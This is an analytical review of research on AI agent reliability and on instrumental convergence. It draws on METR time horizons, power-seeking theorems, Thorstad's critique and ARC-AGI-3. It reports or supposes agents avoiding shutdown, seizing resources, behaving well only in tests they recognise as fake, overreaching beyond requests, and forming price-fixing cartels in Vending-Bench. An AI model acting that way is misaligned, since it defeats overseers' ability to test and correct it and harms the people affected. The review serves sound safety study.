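Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark is too flawed to support any conclusion. One complaint is that the tasks are artificial, because they come with clear instructions, involve no other people or agents, and rarely make a single mistake costly. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness" to capture such differences, and no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. Kwa and colleagues reply that performance on the messier half improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau.

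The human times are open to more serious doubt. METR recruited the testers largely through its employees' professional networks and got only about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour with bonuses for speed, but Witkin points out that an average tester would still earn more by working slowly. When METR compared contractors with the people who maintained its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. If the human times are too long, they inflate the horizons. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the tasks in the main set had public solutions that models could have seen in training.

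METR accepts part of this. It says its horizons are closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do than an experienced employee, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't do eight hours of a typical professional's work. Kwa and colleagues also argue that the trend matters more than the level. If every horizon were ten times too long, the corrected trend would reach any given length about 23 months later at the original doubling time, or about 14 months later at the post-2023 rate.

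That defence assumes a constant error. Witkin replies that experts might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the true trend flatter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested part of this by carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts made the horizons 28 to 47 per cent longer, the opposite of what Witkin's criticism would suggest. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger testers. If it had, the doubling time could change.

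Doublings may not all represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes humans, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth on METR's chart may come from models crossing this flat stretch, but the flat stretch can't explain growth at the longer horizons recent models have reached.

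*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. An extrapolation of METR's chart implied an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon for work inside Google, which would put the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. But the extrapolation converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into horizons, so it isn't METR's own measurement.

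Naam acknowledges that impossible tasks could also account for part of the gap. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length are impossible or too vague to satisfy, no agent can succeed on 80 per cent of them at any length. Even so, a gap this large is strong evidence that the horizon on tidy tasks overstates how long a job one can safely hand over to an agent at work.

### From half the time to nearly always

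A 50 per cent success rate is convenient for measurement but far too low for work that nobody checks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert it in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of fatal error in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its chance of success then decays as a radioactive substance does, and the 50 per cent horizon is the half-life:

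P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

On this model, an agent with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and a sixteenth of 64-hour tasks. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 2^(−*t*/16), so it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take 16 × log₂(1/0.8) hours, or about 5.2 hours. For 90 per cent reliability the tasks must be as short as 2.4 hours, and for 99 per cent about 14 minutes.

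Under constant hazard, the 50 per cent horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80 per cent horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be roughly five times as long. A logistic curve with that ratio has a slope (β) of about 0.86. For the same 16-hour agent, it gives an 80 per cent horizon of 3.2 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of under five minutes. Under this curve, the agent would complete 23 per cent of 64-hour tasks, compared with 6 per cent under constant hazard. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

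Chance also plays a smaller part than the model suggests. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the agent's estimated horizon at the time of about two and a quarter hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random, fewer than one task in ten would come out all successes or all failures over six runs. Much of the apparent unreliability is therefore a fixed difference between tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't.

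A supervisor who learned which tasks fall into which group could delegate the safe ones and keep the others. But two tasks of the same length can look alike beforehand and still fall into different groups, and the division changes with each new model.

### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often people judge an agent's result to be at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This increase makes it hard to argue that agents are improving only on artificial tasks. A client would still have to reject more than half of the work, and would need to know enough about it to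 recognise which results were inadequate.

The research group Epoch AI tried something similar with its own jobs, which include graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as a member of staff would. In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the leading models in October were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's scoring guide. The group repeated the test in November with six models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

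Work that scores 65 per cent can be useful to a colleague who will finish it, but it is much less useful in an autonomous process, where the next step builds on it with about a third still missing.

### Doing more than the task required

All these tests measure whether an agent finishes the job, but an agent can also do far more than the job requires. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) measures this with an "execution autonomy" score from 0 to 100, which rises as an agent's actions go further beyond the request. Song and Qi set the midpoint of 50 using a run from their tests in which a simulated user asked for a secure way to transfer money, and the agent built an entire cryptocurrency transaction system instead of using an existing service. An AI judge compared every other run with that one.

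The share of runs that went further still, scoring above 60, ranged from 9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to 51 per cent for GLM-4.5, which its developer built with agents in mind. Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model, was between them, at 23 per cent. Smaller models may overreach less simply because they can't build as much.

These figures come from Song and Qi's study of misuse, so they don't describe ordinary use. The requests were harmful ones adapted from American court cases, and the figures exclude runs in which agents refused. Software simulated the tools, and no human judged the runs. The result is still relevant to autonomy because nobody had asked for most of this extra work. A person approving each step could have stopped the agent at the first file of the cryptocurrency system, but someone checking only whether the money could move securely might have accepted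 the system.

When Song and Qi gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a more realistic workplace, with plausible files and what looked like internal company applications, its average score rose from 29.6 to 55.2. A test in a bare environment can therefore understate how far an agent will go when it has more files and applications to use.

### Which harms unreliability prevents

An agent that often fails is poorly suited to any harmful project that requires a long chain of successes, especially if one slip would alert the people it threatens. How much protection this gives depends heavily on the shape of the success curve. If an agent with a 16-hour horizon attempts a project that would take a skilled person a month, or 167 working hours, it succeeds about once in 1,400 attempts under constant hazard. Under the logistic curve with Kwa and colleagues' ratio, it succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. Both figures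 come from extending the curves far beyond the tasks anyone has measured, so neither is a forecast, but someone who relied on the first would badly underestimate the agent's chance of success if the second were right.

Repeated attempts weaken the protection further. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and failure has no consequences, an agent has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. The GPT-5 results suggest that attempts are often far from independent, since an agent that can't do a task may fail every time. Repetition therefore helps most with tasks the agent can sometimes do, and least when a failed attempt would expose the agent.

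Accidents result from unreliability, but a moderately reliable agent can be worse than an unreliable one if its owner checks it less. Suppose an agent fails at 50 of every 100 tasks. Its owner checks everything and catches 95 per cent of the failures, so between two and three get through. A better model fails at only five, so its owner checks one task in ten, with the same care, and between four and five failures get through. The number of undetected failures nearly doubles, even though the agent fails a tenth as often.

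These numbers are invented. With them, an owner who checked one task in four would still have about four failures, more than with the old model. To have fewer, the owner would have to keep checking more than half of the work, which removes much of the reason for buying an autonomous agent.

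## Strategic planning: why many goals lead to the same subgoals

People can usually end an accident by noticing it and stepping in, but an agent that plans may have a reason to stop them, even if its goal sounds harmless. Researchers call this the instrumental convergence argument, because plans for very different goals converge on the same instrumental goals.

### Chess robots and digits of π

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computers and energy would help it play, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them from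 their owners. It also has a reason to protect its goal, since it would play less chess with a different one. Omohundro expected such a system to treat any barrier its designers put up as a problem to solve.

He allowed a few exceptions. For example, an agent might gain by adding a desire for revenge to its goals if it could deter attacks by showing rivals the change.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. If both are true, intelligence alone won't give a system good goals, and people can predict some of its behaviour without knowing its final goals.

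The argument is stronger for agents that care about long-term outcomes. Acquiring resources and influence usually takes effort up front and helps later, so an agent that cares only about the next hour gains nothing from a data centre that takes a month to acquire. The agent also needs strategic awareness. AlphaGo has none, so no amount of search would lead it to protect its power supply.

An agent's incentive to acquire resources also depends on whether its goal has a natural stopping point. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, uses the example of calculating digits of π. There is always another digit, so more hardware always helps. An agent that has to book a table for two has little use for more hardware once the restaurant confirms. A limited goal doesn't remove the incentive completely, because an agent that maximises its chance of success can always gain a little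 by checking the booking again. But the gains soon become tiny, and even a small penalty for extra effort would outweigh them.

### A theorem about optimal behaviour

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supports this argument with a proof that assumes nothing about human-like instincts. The proof responds to sceptics who have suggested that the argument merely projects human ambition onto machines.

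The proof concerns Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process adds rewards to the kind of finite environment that Richens and colleagues used, where the current state and the chosen action fix the probability of each next state. A reward function, *R*, assigns a number to each state, and a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy maximises the expected value of

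R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the starting state, s₁ the next one, and so on. If γ is 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. If γ is 0.99, it counts for 90 per cent as much.

Suppose an agent is at a junction. If it turns left, it enters a room that it can never leave. If it turns right, it enters a corridor with three doors, each leading to another such room. We don't know the agent's reward function, so we treat the reward in each state as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. When the discount factor γ is close to 1, the time spent in the corridor hardly matters, and the agent does best by going to the room with the highest reward. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, so turning right is optimal with probability 3/4. With 99 doors, the probability would be 99 per cent.

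A shorter planning horizon weakens the effect. If the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, turning right is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/4. An agent with γ at 0 doesn't look ahead. It compares only the left-hand room with the corridor, so it is equally likely to go either way and has no bias towards keeping options open. The probability of turning right rises to 62.5 per cent when γ is 0.5 and 72.5 per cent when γ is 0.9.

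Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its values among the states, so they don't need to assume independent rewards. If the four rooms have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0, there are 24 arrangements, and only six put the 10 in the left-hand room.

The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, *K* and *L*, that the agent can reach. A long-run outcome here means staying in one state for ever or cycling through several. *L* contains a copy of *K* if swapping some pairs of states turns every outcome in *K* into one in *L*. Provided that any other outcomes worth reaching share no states with those in *K* or *L*, an agent that maximises its average reward over time (the limit as γ approaches 1) satisfies

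P(L) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(K)

P(*L*) is the probability that an optimal policy ends up in *L*, given some distribution over reward functions. The symbol ≥ₘₒₛₜ means that, for any such distribution, at least as many rearrangements of it make P(*L*) larger than P(*K*) as make it smaller. A related result covers every discount rate but requires a stricter symmetry between the options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later showed that if the larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller one, at least *n* times as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This matches the three-to-one ratio in the example.

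The theorem matters for human control because models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, like the left-hand room. Optimal policies therefore tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost reaches one "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score, therefore favour staying alive.

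They define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of the best result an agent could achieve from it, leaving out the reward for the state itself:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of an optimal policy from state *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, the left-hand room has a power of 1/2 and the corridor 3/4.

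Optimal policies don't always seek power in this sense. In another of their examples, a position that can reach three end states has more power than one that can reach two (3/4 compared with 2/3). But moving to the less powerful position is optimal with probability 2/3, because it is the more direct route to the two end states that both positions can reach.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

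Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely behave optimally and usually see only part of their environment, and they say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also note that designers try to choose good reward functions, but they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. They instead require an agent's decision-making to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. One of their examples is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items from many rooms. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no reward for items elsewhere can make it leave. With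 an algorithm that explores further, swapping the reward for a key in the first room with the reward for a sword outside it would make the agent leave.

Developers want to be able to point general agents at many different tasks, which is close to what retargetability means. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as training methods improve, agents will become more retargetable and will therefore seek power under most reward functions.

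However, Turner and Tadepalli note that rewards change a network during training but don't necessarily become the goal it pursues afterwards. They speculate that different rewards would still produce different internal goals, which would be enough for their argument.

Real agents also know less than optimal ones. A policy of buying the winning lottery ticket exists, but it would be odd to say that a buyer who doesn't know the number has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore give a second definition of power that counts only the policies an agent knows how to find. Under this definition, an agent may prefer a position that actually has fewer options because it doesn't know about the options it would have elsewhere. A system with poor strategic awareness could miss opportunities to gain power for the same reason.

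### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that both the informal argument and the theorem fall well short of supporting fears of catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
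- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Anyone who argues that power-seeking leads to catastrophe has to show that an AI agent would lack such values or hold them too weakly to restrain it.

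Turner and colleagues proved a tendency to keep options open, but only conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Other writers have dropped this distinction. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, cites Turner and colleagues' theorem for the claim that seizing control is often the best strategy for achieving a goal.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose the left-hand room in the earlier example becomes a Dreamland of nine states. There are now 12 possible end states, and turning left is optimal with probability 3/4. If this predicted real behaviour, designers could make most agents harmless by adding a large enough Dreamland. A sophisticated agent would more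 likely recognise that the nine states are much the same. In that case, the number of states is also a poor guide to how agents will treat shutdown.

This is a serious problem for the theorem as a prediction, because the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. It weakens the informal argument less. Omohundro's robot avoids shutdown because it can't play chess when it is off, however many states the modeller counts as "off".

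Thorstad's last objection to the theorem is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave. If Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the numbers would turn him into a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Similarly, developers don't assign values to AI systems at random. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the critique, calls this problem "designer neutrality" because the theorems make few assumptions about what designers will do.

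Thorstad is fairly optimistic about how often training produces dangerous goals. He points out that many known cases of training gone wrong involve very simple systems. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. Language models have a much better grasp of what people want. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model's answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

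This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right moral answer and still act badly. GPT-4o itself became malicious when Betley's team fine-tuned it on insecure code. The experiment shows that a model's moral knowledge is not enough to keep it well behaved. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces agents that would disempower humanity, and Thorstad is right that proponents of that claim have to argue for it separately.

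### When power predicts behaviour

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the argument without using Markov decision processes. It considers an agent that makes a series of choices leading to final outcomes, which the agent may rank in any way. The agent's power is the range of probabilities it can give to those outcomes. If one choice offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to take it. If the choice widens the range in every direction, as more money or computing power roughly might, almost any agent will take it and accept at least a small risk to do so. Survival and information fit this pattern, since a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing and an informed one can still ignore what it knows.

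But most real choices involve trade-offs. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three at 1/3 each. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An "easy to please" agent, which likes three outcomes equally and dislikes one, should rule out the bad one, because this guarantees a good result and the alternative gives only a 5/6 chance. A "hard to please" agent, which wants only one outcome, should raise its probability, since 1/2 is better than 1/3. We can't predict an agent's choice from which option gives more power unless we have some idea of which kind of agent it is.

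Tarsney finds that the argument predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive for almost any goal, unless the agent already expects to do very well or the attempt would require sacrificing too much. The argument predicts much less when an agent has many strong rivals and bids for power are risky. Planning therefore adds a lot to the danger of power-seeking in systems with a realistic chance of gaining control, but little in other systems. Generality and autonomy both increase that chance.

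Gaining power also needn't mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, so an agent's power-seeking is more likely to threaten people if its goals conflict with theirs.

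In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reached the more limited result that even agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards leaving less to chance and preserving their desires. But according to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, since it might leave fewer other agents to interact with.

### Agents that nobody could safely test

Theory may not settle what an agent will do, and *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing won't settle it either for sufficiently capable long-term planning agents.

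Cohen and colleagues begin with a reinforcement learning agent that plans over a long period, far more effectively than people can, to maximise its reward. Because the people in charge can withhold the reward, the agent could make it more secure by taking control of whatever supplies it and removing people's ability to interfere, but only if it had the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general, because people can obstruct other long-term goals as well.

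Suppose a developer tests such an agent. If the test offers no real chance to escape human control, even a badly misaligned agent does best by behaving well, because misbehaviour would only lead the developer to correct it or shut it down, so passing the test doesn't show whether the agent is safe. If the test does offer a real chance to escape, the agent may take it, and the test could cause the disaster. The developer could try to make a false opportunity look real, but an agent that plans better than its testers might recognise that it is fake.

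The value of testing therefore depends on how reliably the agent spots false opportunities. Suppose a developer thinks an agent has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, and the agent passes 50 tests. If a misaligned agent would see through each trick 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. The developer could then lower the estimate to below 0.1 per cent. If a misaligned agent would see through each trick 99.9 per cent of the time, the estimate would fall only to 9.6 per cent. The argument is therefore much stronger for agents that clearly outmatch their testers than for agents that sometimes fall for a trick.

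It also depends on whether training produces a system that pursues reward, or some other goal, over a long period. Reinforcement learning often scores language-model agents on separate tasks, which may give them no reason to value anything that happens after the current task. An agent that valued only the reward in the current test would have no reason to pass up an easy chance to cheat for the sake of a later opportunity, so a test could catch it. Training on longer tasks may make this short-sightedness less common.

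Cohen and colleagues' argument also applies only to tests of behaviour. If developers could read an agent's goals from its internal workings, they could detect misalignment without giving the agent a chance to act on it.

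## What tests show about planning and persistent goals

The kind of misaligned planner that Omohundro and Carlsmith worry about would have to plan well, keep to one goal over many steps, and pursue something its makers never asked for. A system could do any of these without the others, so researchers mostly test them separately. They use games and business simulations for planning, repeated trials of the same task for persistence, and staged workplace conflicts for unwanted goals.

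### Learning a game without instructions

Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets, though only by about one line, even though it produces text one small piece at a time. Anthropic researchers examined its internal activity during this task in March 2025. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it", and before the model began the second line, its activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

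The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a much harder test, a set of 135 turn-based games. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, so it has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach that goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on first sight.

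The scoring rewards quick learning. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent's score for the level is

S = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. The cap of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the total. A model that solved the first level of every such game as efficiently as a person, but no later levels, would score 6.7 per cent. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 per cent.

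By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize results in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and condenses it when it grows too long, much as Codex shortens its prompts.

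OpenAI had pressed for this change in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the standard setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the low score to the discarded reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With the new settings, Sol completed all six levels. The foundation replied that using a single setup keeps comparisons between companies fair, but it has since decided to publish both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both for the model that OpenAI released in September.

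| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | About three times OpenAI's earlier score | The Decoder; OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% | Mowshowitz |

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It took notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in which order. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it run code, and its behaviour came close to Carlsmith's description of a planner. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against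 what happened.

A safety test that erases an agent's working memory can badly understate how well the same model plans inside its developer's software.

Systems built for the test have also done well. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56 per cent with open-source software that runs offline. But the foundation warns against concluding much from tailored systems. In its early trials, software that researchers had designed around a few games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at zero on another.

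The games have fixed rules and definite endings, as ARC Prize acknowledges, and no human opponent who changes tactics to stop the player, so they leave out much of strategic planning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but said nobody knew how robust the skill was. He expected plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks in the real world, which fits METR's finding that models do worse where success requires judgment.

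GPT-6.2 Astra's results give him some support. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the model needed 64.1 per cent fewer actions than people on the public games. According to the same report, Theo Browne, a software developer who tested the model early, praised its code reviews and occasional original solutions, but his long-running test, which asks models to rewrite the TypeScript programming language's software in another language, ran for seven days without progress.

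### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can keep a plan going for much longer than a game lasts. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees, bargains with suppliers who may try to exploit it and deals with disruptions. A run takes many millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and the headline score is an average over five runs. Andon Labs, which built the test, has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year.

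In a newer contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a vending machine for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This isn't comparable with the $63,000, because the three machines were competing for customers.

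The contest tests strategic planning more directly than ARC-AGI-3 does, because the best price for each model depended on what the others charged. When the models learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street, they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. It may have suggested the minimum so that its rivals would keep their prices high and it could undercut them, or it may have lost track of its own agreement. The sales record alone isn't enough to tell which.

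A model can collude without unusual business skill. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still underperformed. The models had a legitimate goal, to run a profitable business, but pursued it by fixing prices, which most real owners would forbid.

### How hard a model tries

A low score on a long task can mean that a model lacks the ability or that it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, devised a way to separate these. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

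GD = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

"Actual" is the model's average result on a task, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "full use" is the best average result that an agent with the model's abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, even if they are weak, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Everitt and colleagues used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement is off by a random amount, typically about a tenth of the block's height. To estimate the result of full use of the model's abilities, the researchers first asked it only to find the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured just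 as carefully while building. Suppose towers of two random blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 17, and the towers the model actually builds average 16. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or one half.

In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the simulation randomly changed their moves or interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. The researchers tested eight models in early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the heights was only the first step of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them.

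The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Goal-directedness was also distinct from skill. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified set of towers when that was its only job, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not close the gap between skill and performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

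Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles depend on goal-directedness being limited, so low goal-directedness is not simply a defect. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. An agent that used every ability it had to increase its vending profits would also organise a cartel if it could, unless it valued something else.

The method assumes that a model does its best on the small tasks and understands how they fit together. It also measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt. A model that takes too few measurements might be following a habit from training, such as keeping its answers short. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore examines models' internal representations as well as their actions. It makes much the same point as Cohen and colleagues, that good behaviour becomes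 weaker evidence of alignment as models improve.

### Consistent errors and random ones

If a system pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should point in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, because its average answer is correct. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model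 and 1 for the second.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and multiple-choice questions about safety. They measured error on the software repairs by which automated tests the model's code passed or failed.

Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions might take longer and produce more scattered mistakes, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were about as accurate on average as shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt.

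Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. In another experiment, small models were trained to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

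Averaging several attempts reduces incoherence. If a model's squared bias is 1 and its variance is 3, its incoherence is 75 per cent. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 0.75 and the incoherence to 43 per cent. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average actions such as sending an email.

### What inconsistency means for the fear of coherent planners

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. If they are right, the instrumental convergence argument describes an unlikely kind of system. A months-long plan to gain power would require thousands of actions that serve the same end, and variance tends to build up over a long sequence unless something corrects it. They add that training a system to optimise for anything takes considerable effort,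 so a stable goal is unlikely to appear by default.

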